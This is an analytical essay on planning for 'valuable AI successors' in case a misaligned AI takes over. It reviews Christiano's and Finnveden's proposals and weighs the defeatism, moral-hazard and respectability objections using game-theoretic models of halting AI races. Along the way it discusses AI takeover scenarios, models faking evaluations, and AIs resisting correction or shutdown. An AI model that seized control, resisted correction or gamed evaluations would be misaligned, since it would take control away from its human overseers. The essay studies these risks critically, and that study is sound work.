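# Objections to planning for valuable AI successors: defeatism, moral hazard and respectability

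## What it means to plan for AI successors

Successor planning is work done now so that, if AI takes control of the world from humanity, the AI in control is morally valuable or well disposed. A valuable successor is an AI, or a civilization of AIs, whose existence and actions would be good by some defensible moral standard. Successor planning comes from AI safety research, and Paul Christiano and Lukas Finnveden, whose proposals this section describes, both treat it as a fallback in case the better plans, alignment and a halt to AI development, fail.

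Alignment means making AI systems try to do what their human overseers intend. If a robot assistant buys apples because it wrongly believes its owner prefers them to oranges, it has made a mistake, but it is still aligned because it was trying to serve its owner. A misaligned system is trying to do something else, though it may behave helpfully for as long as that suits its purpose. Alignment is also separate from goodness, since an aligned AI with a cruel owner would do cruel things. Successor planning starts from the possibility that a misaligned AI could, in principle, do good things.

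Takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over the world without humanity's consent. Policy documents more often use the broader term "loss of control". The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, applies the term to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, compared existing definitions and found that some implicitly include failures already happening in current systems, while others require that there be no clear path to regaining control. Takeover is a loss of control in this second, more severe sense.

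A halt is an enforced international stop to the development of more powerful AI. One contributor to the expert essays in Imagining the Digital Future's *Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don't work 100%* (2026) wrote that survival, if it is possible, probably depends on international limits on AI that can outthink us, until alignment methods catch up. On this view, a halt gives researchers more time to work on alignment, so the two plans are complementary.

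### Why some people expect both plans to fail

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* sets out the pessimistic case about alignment and links it to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. On this argument, training an AI with anything like current techniques gives it motivations that are alien to ours in at least some respects. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could take over the world. It would then optimize hard for whatever it most wanted, and hard optimization for alien goals would leave almost nothing that humans value.

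The same essay gives two reasons to doubt the first step. Developers begin by training current models on a vast amount of human writing, which plausibly leaves the models with many human-like concepts. The essay also argues that safety does not require an AI whose long-term goals we would be happy to see pursued to the limit, because nobody has to build an AI with such goals. People who take the danger seriously therefore disagree about how likely alignment is to fail. People close to the work are still worried. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described a dangerously fast-widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it.

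People who doubt that AI development can be halted point to competition. A company or country that stopped alone would fall behind its rivals, and one that joined an agreement could gain by cheating on it. Some people building the technology already think a halt is impossible. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI lab who described superintelligence as something "which we cannot stop at this point". This is one anonymous remark, though Teslo found the same resignation common in San Francisco.

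Someone who puts a substantial probability on both failures faces a question that neither plan answers: does it matter which AI takes over?

### Finnveden's backup plans

*Project Ideas*, which the research organization Forethought released in January 2024 and updated in May 2025, contains the fullest list of ways to plan for AI successors, under the heading "backup plans". Finnveden, a researcher on AI risk, splits the problem into two questions. The first is what properties we would prefer misaligned AIs to have if they seize power. The second is how we could realistically have influenced those properties, given that our methods were too weak to make the AIs safe.

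Finnveden argues that developers who cannot make an AI obey might still be able to make it kind, because traits may differ in how hard they are to instill. The trait that matters most for safety is corrigibility, a willingness to let humans correct the system or shut it down. It may be an unnatural trait that training rarely produces, since almost any goal gives an agent some reason to resist interference. A lack of spite might be far easier to instill. The practical case for the backup plans depends on this difference, which nobody has demonstrated.

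Finnveden sorts the desirable traits into three groups. Traits in the first group would improve a misaligned AI's interactions with other powerful actors. These actors include humans, at a stage when AIs have escaped control and have a credible chance of winning but humanity can still fight. They also include other misaligned AIs and alien civilizations, and some of those civilizations might share many of our values. The simplest trait in this group is a lack of spite, where spite means wanting to frustrate others' desires for its own sake. Finnveden adds that a mild desire for retribution might be acceptable if it discouraged bad behavior without escalating conflict.

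Another trait in the group is diminishing returns to resources. An AI with this trait gets most of what it wants from a modest share, so it has less reason to gamble on taking the rest. As an illustration, suppose an AI can either fight humanity, with an even chance of gaining everything or nothing, or accept a settlement that gives it 40 percent of all resources, and that having everything is worth 1 to it. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, the fight is worth 0.5 and the settlement 0.4, so it fights. If it values them in proportion to the square root of their amount, the fight is still worth 0.5 but the settlement is worth about 0.63, so it settles.

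Finnveden lists a possible reason to prefer AIs that follow evidential decision theory. This theory recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will go, whereas causal decision theory recommends the act that will cause the best results. The two can recommend different acts in a universe large enough to contain many distant agents who reason alike. An evidential reasoner can treat its own choice to cooperate as evidence that those agents are cooperating too. It may therefore behave more generously toward values it does not share, even though it can never meet the agents who hold them.

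The second group consists of AIs that we may have moral or decision-theoretic reasons to empower, largely for their own sake. One way to create such an AI would be to give it values similar to human ones. Finnveden is skeptical of this because human values are complex, and a developer skilled enough to copy a large share of them into an AI could probably have made it safe in the first place. Another way is to use the test Christiano proposed, described below.

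The remaining group of traits amounts to goodwill toward humans. The modest hope is that an AI that keeps nearly the whole universe for its own ends might still leave people a small utopia on Earth, because our solar system is a negligible fraction of what it could reach. Even slight concern for what humans want could be enough, provided the AI has no active wish to harm us and no special use for Earth in the next few years. Developers might instill that concern directly, or they might earn it by treating AI systems decently. An AI with some sense of justice could be better disposed toward a species that had done so than toward an indifferent one.

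Finnveden proposes research on AI personality to learn which of these traits anyone can influence. Researchers would vary the training data, training method and prompts, and measure how a model's inclinations change. They might give models dilemmas with explicit payoffs, or cases where the nice act and the honorable act differ. They could also test whether training only on zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always another's loss, makes models spiteful. The closest precedent Finnveden cites is a study by Ethan Perez and colleagues, who measured how model size and training on human feedback affected inclinations that nobody had deliberately trained.

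Fine-tuning a model, that is, training it further on examples of the desired behavior, might fix only the cases that developers can test. The behavior has to last into a world where humans have lost control, and developers can't train a model in that situation. Finnveden therefore puts more weight on traits that appear fairly often without much searching. As a last resort, he suggests training several models under different conditions and deploying whichever scores best. This would still have a large chance of failing, because a capable model might work out what the evaluators wanted and fake it.

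Finnveden makes limited claims for this research. It could help alignment directly if it identified a kind of training that often produces corrigible behavior. Finnveden guesses that the added chance of influencing other traits makes the research perhaps three times as exciting, rather than a hundred times. Finnveden also says that every scheme for giving misaligned AIs better values would be "significantly worse than successfully building AI systems that are aligned and corrigible".

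### Christiano's question about unaligned AI

Finnveden was building on a question that Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked in the 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* Christiano observed that many people feel we should be glad for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do, much as parents are glad for their children. Christiano thought it just as accurate to compare AI to a corporation. It is far from obvious that anyone should be glad if an automated PepsiCo spread through the galaxies maximizing some analog of profit.

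The essay separates two properties that are easy to confuse. One is having good preferences, so that the world goes well when the AI gets what it wants. The other is being a moral patient, a being whose own suffering or welfare matters. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a commentary written with the help of language models, illustrates the difference with animals, which many people think can suffer but few would put in charge. For the long-run future, Christiano cared mostly about preferences. He worried that compassionate people would go from rightly arguing that we should not mistreat conscious machines to saying that we should welcome whatever those machines decide to do. Companies will also be able to design AIs to attract sympathy, so sympathy is a poor guide to which AIs deserve power.

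Christiano defines a good successor as an AI to which one would rather give the world than accept a gamble with a 10 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and aligned AI is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor must deliver at least nine-tenths of the value of aligned AI. In 2018, Christiano guessed that misaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would, on average, recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing at alignment, but that more thought could move the estimate to zero or above 90 percent. Because this average is low and uncertain, a plan for AI successors depends almost entirely on telling the good candidates from the rest.

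The essay's test is a thought experiment, and Christiano himself called the argument insane. We would simulate an Earth and let evolution run until it produced a civilization slightly less mature than ours, then show its members the real world and hand them control of it. If every civilization did this, each would give up its own planet and receive another, and all of them would avoid the risk of extinction that comes with building AI. But freeloaders would accept a new world and keep the old one, so the simulators should first check whether their creations are cooperative, meaning that they would themselves give control to a civilization of their own making if it passed the same check. The last condition matters because a civilization that handed power to just anyone would be no better than one chosen at random.

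There are two arguments for empowering simulated beings who pass the test. The moral argument is based on the golden rule, because these beings are in a position like ours and have done what we would want done for us. The pragmatic argument is that we can't be sure we are the simulators, and if we are inside someone else's test, we pass it by cooperating.

Both arguments rely on the tested beings resembling us. Christiano found the case extremely compelling if an AI came from exactly the same range of possible civilizations as humanity, and confusing otherwise. Today's language models did not evolve in a simulated world, so they resemble us much less. The commentary adds that the test depends heavily on what "nice" means, that a simulated civilization might pretend to be nice to pass it, and that its members might suffer in the process.

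Christiano concluded that even someone who knew how to build an AI that would probably be a good successor should strongly prefer to build an aligned AI, because an aligned AI keeps every option open, including creating other kinds of minds later. He called the search for good successors "a plausible Plan B". It had received very little work, even compared with alignment, and he thought it might be a much easier problem.

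### Planning for takeover, wanting it and choosing it

Successor planning has some close neighbors, and critics and defenders both lose track of the borders.

Successionism is the view that AI should replace humanity, or that this would be welcome. Ginevra Lily Davis's essay *The Silicon Man*, which Teslo quotes, describes humans as "an intermediary step" whose purpose may be to create their successors. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label lets people escape criticism if they reject it but still want posthuman versions of themselves to displace our species. People can plan for AI successors without being successionists, because they can regard an AI takeover as a catastrophe and still think some takeovers would be worse than others.

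Successor planning is for the case where alignment has failed and nobody has asked for humanity's consent. It differs from "handoverism", the view that humanity should choose to give control to AI, which was openly disputed in late 2026. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines handoverism as a belief in giving some all-powerful AI ultimate control over the direction of our species. An essay in Forethought's newsletter, for example, argues that letting AIs pursue the good is desirable if it beats the alternative, and that the future is likely to be far from ideal by default. Advocates of handover usually picture an AI whose good character people have somehow confirmed.

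Christiano's essay falls on both sides of this distinction. It defines a good successor in terms of a decision to hand over the world, and its Plan B is to build such an AI on purpose if alignment proves too hard. Finnveden's backup plans involve much less deliberate handover, since most of them concern AIs that seize power against our wishes.

Concern for the welfare of AI systems is also distinct from planning for successors, because it is about what humans may do to AIs. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it would be extremely challenging to avoid both mistreating them and creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity. One can hold that view without any opinion on who should inherit the world. The two subjects overlap in Finnveden's suggestion that treating AIs decently might earn goodwill.

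Critics raise three objections to successor planning. The defeatism objection is that preparing for takeover signals acceptance of it and encourages others to accept it too. The moral hazard objection is that people who expect a gentler takeover will push less hard for a halt, because people tend to take less care to prevent a loss when it would harm them less. The respectability objection is that serious work on good successors lends respectability to successionists, and to accelerationists, who think AI development should go as fast as possible.

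## The charge that planning amounts to giving up

A halt works only if several governments hold back together, and each will hold back only if it expects the others to. Those expectations depend partly on what well-informed people seem to believe. Successor planners know a lot about AI and worry about it more than most. When they discuss what sort of AI should be in charge after humans, other people may reasonably conclude that the experts have given up on a halt. The planning would then make a halt less likely whether or not the plans were any good, while its benefits are still speculative.

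At full strength, the defeatism objection makes three claims, and one can be true when another is false. The first is that planning for takeover expresses a belief that the fight is lost. The second is that planning spreads this belief to people who did not hold it, and the third is that the belief, once widespread, makes defeat more likely. A candidate might draft a concession speech before election day, for example. The draft doesn't express despair, because sensible candidates write one however well they are polling. But if a newspaper publishes it, volunteers may decide that the campaign is finished, and if enough of them quit, the candidate will lose.

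### An insurance policy against extinction

The clearest published argument about whether planning amounts to giving up began with a proposal mostly about climate change and disease. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) suggested building artificial successors to save some of what is valuable about humanity if we are about to die out. They borrow the philosopher Guy Kahane's premise that a thing matters in proportion to what it contributes to the total value around it. If there is no valuable life elsewhere, life on Earth holds all the value in the universe, and humans probably hold most of that. On this view, our extinction would be a loss on a cosmic scale, and we should try to save at least part of that value.

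Lavazza and Vilaça think the proposal would be worth considering only if climate change had become irreversible and nobody could move people to other planets. Humanity could then build humanoid robots that learn to imitate particular people, as the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* studies a sick girl so that it can take her place. The robots would probably not be conscious, so they would preserve only part of the value. But they might later restart life from chemical components, or speed up the evolution of simple organisms toward something like us. Since people would never agree on which human traits to pass on, a machine learning algorithm would select them. Lavazza and Vilaça also consider using advanced AI to prevent the extinction, but they think it might come too late, because even a superintelligence might not be able to reverse climate change in time or find a cure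 for every virus.

In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Alexandre Erler (2024) objects that the proposal is "too quick to accept the prospect of human extinction". Erler also worries that the effort successors would require might be better spent on avoiding extinction, including through work on AI safety.

Erler then takes back much of this charge, conceding that one could fairly call it "even irresponsible" to think only about prevention and ignore the worst case, because nobody can be certain that prevention will work. But Erler also argues that a world of successors would not be worth much if they were unconscious. Few of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even if we used them to finish an ambitious novel that no conscious being would ever read.

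Lavazza and Vilaça replied in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024) that they neither accept extinction quickly nor want to hasten it. They argue that prevention and planning for successors are compatible, because successors are "like an insurance policy" in case prevention fails. This seems right about attitude, since a person who buys fire insurance has not accepted that the house will burn down. It is a weaker answer to Erler's point about resources, because two compatible projects can still compete for the same researchers and money. Successor planning has so far attracted too little work to compete much with other projects, but that would change if it grew.

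Walter Glannon also wrote a commentary on the proposal. Lavazza and Vilaça report in *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024) that he asked whether creating successors could produce value at all, and whether machines without our freedom to go wrong would be superior to fallible humans. Lavazza and Vilaça replied that the successors would be fallible too, because they would be dealing with one another in a changed and unpredictable environment. They agreed with Glannon that machine learning could not guarantee successors much better than us, since it would be working from human concepts. This dispute, too, is about how much value the policy would produce, which is a serious question for anyone planning successors but has little to do with defeatism.

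### When the AI is the disaster

Erler's more damaging point is that if AI itself causes human extinction, a rogue superintelligence could stop anyone from creating successors, or take the computing resources those successors would need.

Lavazza and Vilaça anticipated this objection. Their first paper suggests that if enough successors were ready in time, a network of them might defeat the rebel AI. Erler replies that this assumes the safety problem has already been solved, because a friendly network strong enough to protect the successors should be strong enough to protect us. Lavazza and Vilaça also note that a superintelligence might destroy humanity by accident and have no interest in seizing every resource, so successors could still take our place. Erler allows that this might happen, but a plan that works only if the superintelligence permits it is not satisfactory insurance.

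Their remaining answer is that the rogue AI might itself be a "super-successor". Humans would have created and educated it, so it would carry forward much of what we have been and done. Erler finds this unlikely. In the usual scenarios, the system is a powerful tool, probably without consciousness, that perversely pursues a goal we gave it, for example by giving everyone cancer in order to find a cure as fast as possible. The super-successor answer is more open to the charge of defeatism than anything else in the exchange, because it offers consolation for the catastrophe with very little reason to think the consolation is real.

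In their later reply, Lavazza and Vilaça argue that safety is a problem for Erler's preferred approach too, because an AI built to save humanity from some other threat could also go rogue. They are right, but the insurance still fails in the disaster that most concerns successor planners.

Finnveden's backup plans are less exposed to this criticism. They don't depend on a separate set of successors surviving the rogue AI, because they are meant to influence what the rogue AI is like. Erler's dilemma applies to them only if kindness is as hard to instill as obedience.

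### What outsiders can infer from a plan

The latest exchange shows how easily readers can overlook the condition in a conditional proposal. In a 2025 article, Torres cited the robot proposal in a footnote objecting to "digital eugenics". Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, protested that the proposal advocates neither humanity's extinction nor its replacement. It concerns what would be better than doing nothing if extinction were imminent and irreversible. Vilaça is right about the structure of the argument, but the original paper also suggests that the successors would be, at least potentially, morally better than us, which a reader could understandably take as approval.

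Defenders of successor planning usually reply that people can plan for an outcome without expecting it. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 10 percent has a reason to plan for it, and so does someone who puts it at 90 percent. This reply is logically correct, and it refutes the claim that planning *must* express a belief that takeover can't be prevented.

Outsiders can still learn something from the fact that a person is planning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all AI safety researchers privately think a halt is hopeless, and that 20 percent of that half work on successors, compared with 10 percent of the researchers who still have hope. Two-thirds of the successor planners will then have given up, so an outsider who knows only that a researcher is a planner should raise the estimated chance that the researcher has given up from one-half to two-thirds. The outsider is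 sensibly more pessimistic about what experts think, even though no planner has made a forecast.

Planners can prevent most of this by stating their odds. Christiano and Finnveden say they prefer aligned AI, but readers can't infer from that what either of them expects. A researcher who wrote "I think a halt has a 40 percent chance and I support it; this work is for the other 60 percent" would leave readers much less to guess.

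### Whether successor planners spread pessimism

Pessimism about halting AI does reach lawmakers. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the US Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight, where industry witnesses frequently suggested that the development of AI was unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. He said of the experts' proposal for a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." The study attributes this to a belief in technological inevitability. Blumenthal may just have been reading the politics of the time correctly, so the hearings are weak evidence that the industry's testimony changed anyone's mind. The pessimism at the hearings came from people like Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, not from anyone planning successors.

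A government deciding whether to trust a rival has better evidence than the mood of AI safety researchers, which supports the reply that a few researchers are too weak a signal to move states. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centers, which other states could easily observe. They add that whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring mechanisms on the chips could help check compliance. An essay about backup plans should have almost no influence on a government that has evidence of that kind.

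But Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, think expert warnings triggered political action in 2023. That year, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Hundreds of researchers, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, then signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction. By the end of the year, the US president had signed an executive order on AI safety, and 28 countries had signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at Bletchley Park in England. If Roussel and colleagues are right, experts publicly giving up could presumably discourage such action.

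It took famous names and mass signatures to get that response, but successor planning consists of a few essays and lists of research projects that most officials will never see. So the claim that such planning spreads defeatism looks weak at present. It would become much stronger if prominent researchers announced that they were leaving the campaign for a halt in order to work on successors.

### How losing confidence could end a halt

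A belief that the race can't be stopped might still be self-fulfilling, whoever spreads it. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that if artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking) does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

A simple game between two states shows how the same thing could happen to a halt. Each state either halts or continues, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the payoffs to one state, and the other faces the same choices. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters. Each state likes a joint halt best and does worst if it halts alone, because its rival pulls ahead.

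| | The other state halts | The other state continues |
|---|---|---|
| **This state halts** | 4 | 0 |
| **This state continues** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability this state assigns to the other halting. On average, halting is worth 4*p* and continuing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Halting is therefore better only when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* is above two-thirds.

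Suppose each state is 70 percent confident that the other will halt. Halting is worth 2.80 and continuing 2.70, so both halt. At 65 percent, halting is worth 2.60 and continuing 2.65, so both continue, and each ends up with 2 instead of 4. The pessimists turn out to be right, although only the states' beliefs about each other have changed. Even a state that doesn't doubt its rival's good intentions will continue if it suspects that the rival no longer trusts it to halt, because the rival would then continue.

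But the mechanism works only near the two-thirds threshold. A fall in confidence from 95 to 90 percent would change nothing, nor would a fall from 40 to 35. Since no halt is in force today, the more realistic worry is that pessimism will keep confidence from ever rising above two-thirds.

### Whether the real race has this shape

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, regardless of what the other does, so confidence in the other side doesn't change the choice. If the AI race is like that, pessimism can't ruin a halt, because the states wouldn't have agreed to one anyway. Abraham, Kavner and Moon modeled a race between two countries for the research organization RAND in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). When the advantage of being first is greater than the perceived risk of moving fast, the countries in their model tend to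 accelerate. When the perceived risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, calculates how high the risk must be for the race to become a stag hunt, a game named after two hunters who can catch a stag only if both turn up. Suppose a state that builds superintelligence alone has a probability *q* of losing control and suffering a loss *D*, and otherwise gains *W*. If neither state builds, the payoff is zero. Building alone is then worthwhile only if (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qD*, which means *q* must be less than *W*/(*W* + *D*). If the loss is nine times as large as the gain, the threshold is a 10 percent chance of losing control. If they are equal, it is 50 percent. Above the threshold, the race is a stag hunt. The game in the table is a stag hunt, so each state's best choice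 depends on how confident it is that the other will hold back.

Roussel and colleagues have a more detailed model, in which racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. They find four possible situations. If states think losing control would be harmful enough, each pauses regardless of what the other does. If they think it would do little harm, both race. When one state has a clear lead, it may pause while the one behind races to catch up. The remaining situation, which they call Trust, is the only one where the outcome depends on whether each state believes the other will pause.

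Suppose two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all contest, with fairly little uncertainty about the technology. By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, they are in the Trust situation whenever they think losing control would be between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Real governments could easily have views in that range, so the self-fulfilling part of the objection deserves to be taken seriously. The model simplifies a lot, though. It treats the harm from losing control as fixed and agreed on by everyone, and each country as one decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues list both as limitations, and they expect that adding more countries would make a pause harder to sustain.

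The confidence needed for a halt also depends heavily on the payoffs. In Katzke and Futerman's example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and restraint alone 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will, so a drop in its confidence from 70 to 65 percent wouldn't change its decision. Katzke and Futerman expect the real threshold to be low because they think a race would risk both war between great powers and loss of control.

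They also describe a case where a lack of confidence in a rival's restraint decides the outcome. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that if it doesn't build, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. If it put the chance of China building at 5 percent, it would hold back, though its opinion of the technology would be the same.

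### The same plans can be a warning

Successor planning could also make a halt more likely. If a government learns that serious researchers are preparing for AI takeover, it may conclude that takeover is a real possibility, and that fear would give it more reason to stop.

We can add this to the two-state game. Let *d* be the extra harm to both states if either continues, since an uncontrolled AI would threaten everyone. The payoff for a joint halt stays at 4, and the other three payoffs fall by *d*. Halting is then the better choice when *p* is above 2/(3 + *d*). If *d* is 1, the threshold drops from 67 percent to 50 percent. Even a *d* of 0.08 lowers it to just under 65 percent, which is enough to restore the halt that collapsed in the original example. In this game, a slight increase in fear of AI can make up for a modest loss of faith in the other government. Roussel and colleagues reach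 a similar conclusion with their larger model, in which a pause becomes more stable as the perceived harm from losing control rises.

However, both governments have to be afraid, and each has to know that the other is. Abraham and colleagues conclude that states will keep accelerating until they can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the risks. A few essays on AI personality will not create that common knowledge. If successor planning is too obscure to spread despair among governments, it is also too obscure to do much to alarm them.

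If it does become better known, a lot will depend on which message people take from it. The work assumes that alignment may fail, which is a reason to halt, and that a halt may fail, which is a reason not to rely on one. Planners can stress the danger and openly support a halt, but they can't so easily avoid the fact that their work is meant to make takeover less terrible. If governments came to believe that the work had succeeded, *d* would shrink and the threshold would rise again, which is the worry behind the moral hazard objection.

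## The charge that a softer worst case weakens efforts to prevent it

The moral hazard objection is that successor planning, by making AI takeover less terrible, could weaken governments' motive to prevent it. A government might then lose interest in a halt even if it were confident that its rivals would honor one.

The phrase "moral hazard" comes from the insurance trade. The economist Kenneth Arrow discussed it in a 1963 article on medical care. Ideally, Arrow wrote, insurance would cover only events outside the policyholder's control, but real events rarely fit that description. A house fire may be mostly bad luck, but carelessness makes one more likely, and an owner with a generous policy has less reason to be careful. The owner need not be dishonest, and may just never get around to replacing the old wiring. Insurers respond by making customers pay part of the loss. Arrow still thought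 the case for insurance was overwhelming, so he treated moral hazard as a drawback to weigh against the benefits.

### Why a smaller loss makes prevention less worthwhile

Successor planning is a form of what the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker called self-insurance in 1972. Self-insurance reduces the size of a loss without relying on anyone else for compensation, which nobody will pay humanity after a takeover. Ehrlich and Becker distinguished it from self-protection, which reduces the probability of a loss. Keeping valuables in a fireproof safe is self-insurance against fire, while replacing old wiring is self-protection. A halt and alignment research are self-protection against takeover.

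Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, sets out Ehrlich and Becker's basic model. A person with wealth *w* spends *e* on prevention and faces a loss *L* with probability *f*(*e*), which falls as *e* rises. If *u* measures how much the person values a given amount of wealth, the expected value of the whole situation is

*f*(*e*) × *u*(*w* − *e* − *L*) + (1 − *f*(*e*)) × *u*(*w* − *e*).

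The benefit of a little more prevention is the fall in *f* multiplied by the gap between *u*(*w* − *e*) and *u*(*w* − *e* − *L*). A smaller *L* narrows that gap, so the same fall in probability brings less benefit.

Suppose new wiring costs $1,500 and lowers the chance of a fire by two percentage points. If a fire would destroy $100,000 of property, the wiring saves $2,000 on average and is worth buying. If the owner already has a safe that would limit the loss to $60,000, the wiring saves only $1,200 on average, and an owner who goes by the averages won't buy it.

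Ehrlich and Becker also described how insurance can encourage prevention, as the blog Healthcare Economist summarizes. If an insurer can see that a customer is being careful, it can charge less, which gives the customer a reason to keep preventing fires. A fair price for a dollar of cover is *f*/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the chance of a fire, so the price falls from about 5.3 cents to 4.2 cents when that chance falls from 5 percent to 4 percent. No insurer offers humanity a discount for trying harder to prevent takeover, so planning for a softer worst case doesn't come with this incentive.

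Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, apply the same ideas to governments, which usually can't buy insurance either. They imagine an island that can build dikes against floods and store food for flood years. With dikes six feet high, a flood comes every six years, so in each of the five dry years the island must set aside a fifth of the food it will need. With dikes fifteen feet high, a flood comes every eleven years, and a tenth is enough. Higher dikes therefore reduce the amount of food the island must set aside each dry year. If the officials in charge of the dikes ignore that saving, they build too little. In the simplest version of the model they build nothing, because the stored food makes up for the whole loss and leaves no shortfall for the dikes to prevent. Ihori and McGuire call this moral hazard "self-inflicted", since the island can't pass its losses on to anyone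 else.

Successor planning would only slightly reduce the gain from preventing a takeover. Suppose a future under human control is worth 1 and a takeover by an AI without value is worth 0. Suppose also that, without planning, one takeover in ten would produce a valuable successor, worth half as much as human control. The average takeover is then worth 0.05, and preventing one gains 0.95. If planning raises the share of valuable successors from 10 to 12 percent, preventing a takeover gains 0.94. Someone who cared only about this total would have about 1 percent less reason to want a halt.

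So a well-informed person who agreed with these numbers should hardly relax at all. Moral hazard would do serious damage only if people overestimated what the planning had achieved, or had some private reason to find it comforting.

### Who would relax

Most members of the public want to stay alive and want their children to live too. Parents who insure a toddler's life still watch the child just as closely near a road, because money can't replace what they would lose. For the same reason, a wise and happy civilization of AIs would be little comfort to people who expected to die as it arrived. Someone who cares mainly about surviving gains almost nothing from a valuable successor, so the prospect of one gives them almost no reason to relax.

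Goodwill toward humans, one of the traits Finnveden hopes to encourage, is an exception, because an AI with that trait might let people live. In the backup plans for Forethought, Finnveden thinks it reasonably likely that a misaligned AI would leave us a small utopia because of trade with distant civilizations. Anyone persuaded of this has a selfish reason to worry less about takeover, but I doubt many voters would be persuaded.

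Governments would lose power to an AI whether it was kind or cruel, and they also have rivals to think about. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states deploy a technology before learning how to minimize its risks. The outcome depends largely on how hostile the competitors are and how capable the trailing one is. Compared with these concerns, the character of a hypothetical successor seems unlikely to sway many ministers. However, some officials might believe that an AI built at home would carry their nation's values even after escaping their control, and prefer that to a rival's victory. They would have a reason to relax, and research on good successors might encourage them even if the belief was false.

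An AI company's investors would lose everything in a takeover, even if the AI were saintly, so successor planning leaves the commercial calculation unchanged. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing for a commercial prize, where a catastrophe destroys every company's stake. In Gan's illustrative numbers, the companies already show very little restraint, so successor planning could not reduce it by much. Each company counts only a third of the danger it adds, and slowing down hurts its chance of winning the prize. A racing company would accept another month's delay only if that month removed 33 times as much danger as the companies would require if they set a common pace.

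The people who run AI companies may care about more than the share price. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on how people respond to safer technology, models this case. A company chooses how capable an AI to build, *C*, after others have done an amount *S* of safety work. The chance of survival is *e*^(−*C*/*S*), where *e* here is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. If everyone survives, the outcome is worth *C* + *k* to the company's leaders, where *k* is how much better they consider life without AI than a catastrophe. Their best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*. If they dread the catastrophe less, *k* is smaller, so they build a more capable AI and take more risk.

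The essay is mostly about changes in *S*, but successor planning would affect *k*. If *S* is 2 and *k* is 1, the leaders choose *C* = 1 and the chance of survival is 61 percent. If they come to think that a takeover would be slightly less bad, so that *k* falls to 0.9, they choose *C* = 1.1 and the chance of survival falls to 58 percent. If they thought a takeover no worse than life without AI, the chance would be 37 percent. The leaders are right by their own standards to take the extra risk, but they also impose it on everyone else, including people who see nothing good in the successor.

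This happens only if safety concerns are holding the company back. If the most capable AI it could build was *C* = 0.8, it would build that whether *k* was 1 or 0.9. A commenter on the essay doubts that safety concerns restrain companies much now and thinks they may never do so. The essay's author accepts that they don't at present, but expects this could change once a system would bring utopia if it works and disaster if it doesn't.

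In Gan's model, companies respond to more productive safety research by racing faster, which cancels part of the safety gain. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and companies kept their old pace, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent. Over a range of such improvements, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. These figures are for work that makes a catastrophe less likely, so they are only a rough guide to how companies would respond if it became less bad.

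*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides a little experimental evidence against this charge. Players often chose the unsafe option even in the version where the maximum private risk was 90 percent. If players are this reckless when they stand to lose, making the loss milder may not make them much more reckless. However, the experiment varied the probability of a private loss, not its size, and losing a game is very different from a real catastrophe.

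Moral cover may matter more than any of these calculations. An engineer who wants to build powerful AI for the money or the excitement might hesitate because it could kill everyone. The thought that the AI would at least be a worthy successor makes it easier to go ahead. A vague impression that serious people have looked into the idea is enough to provide this reassurance, even without a probability or a sound paper to support it.

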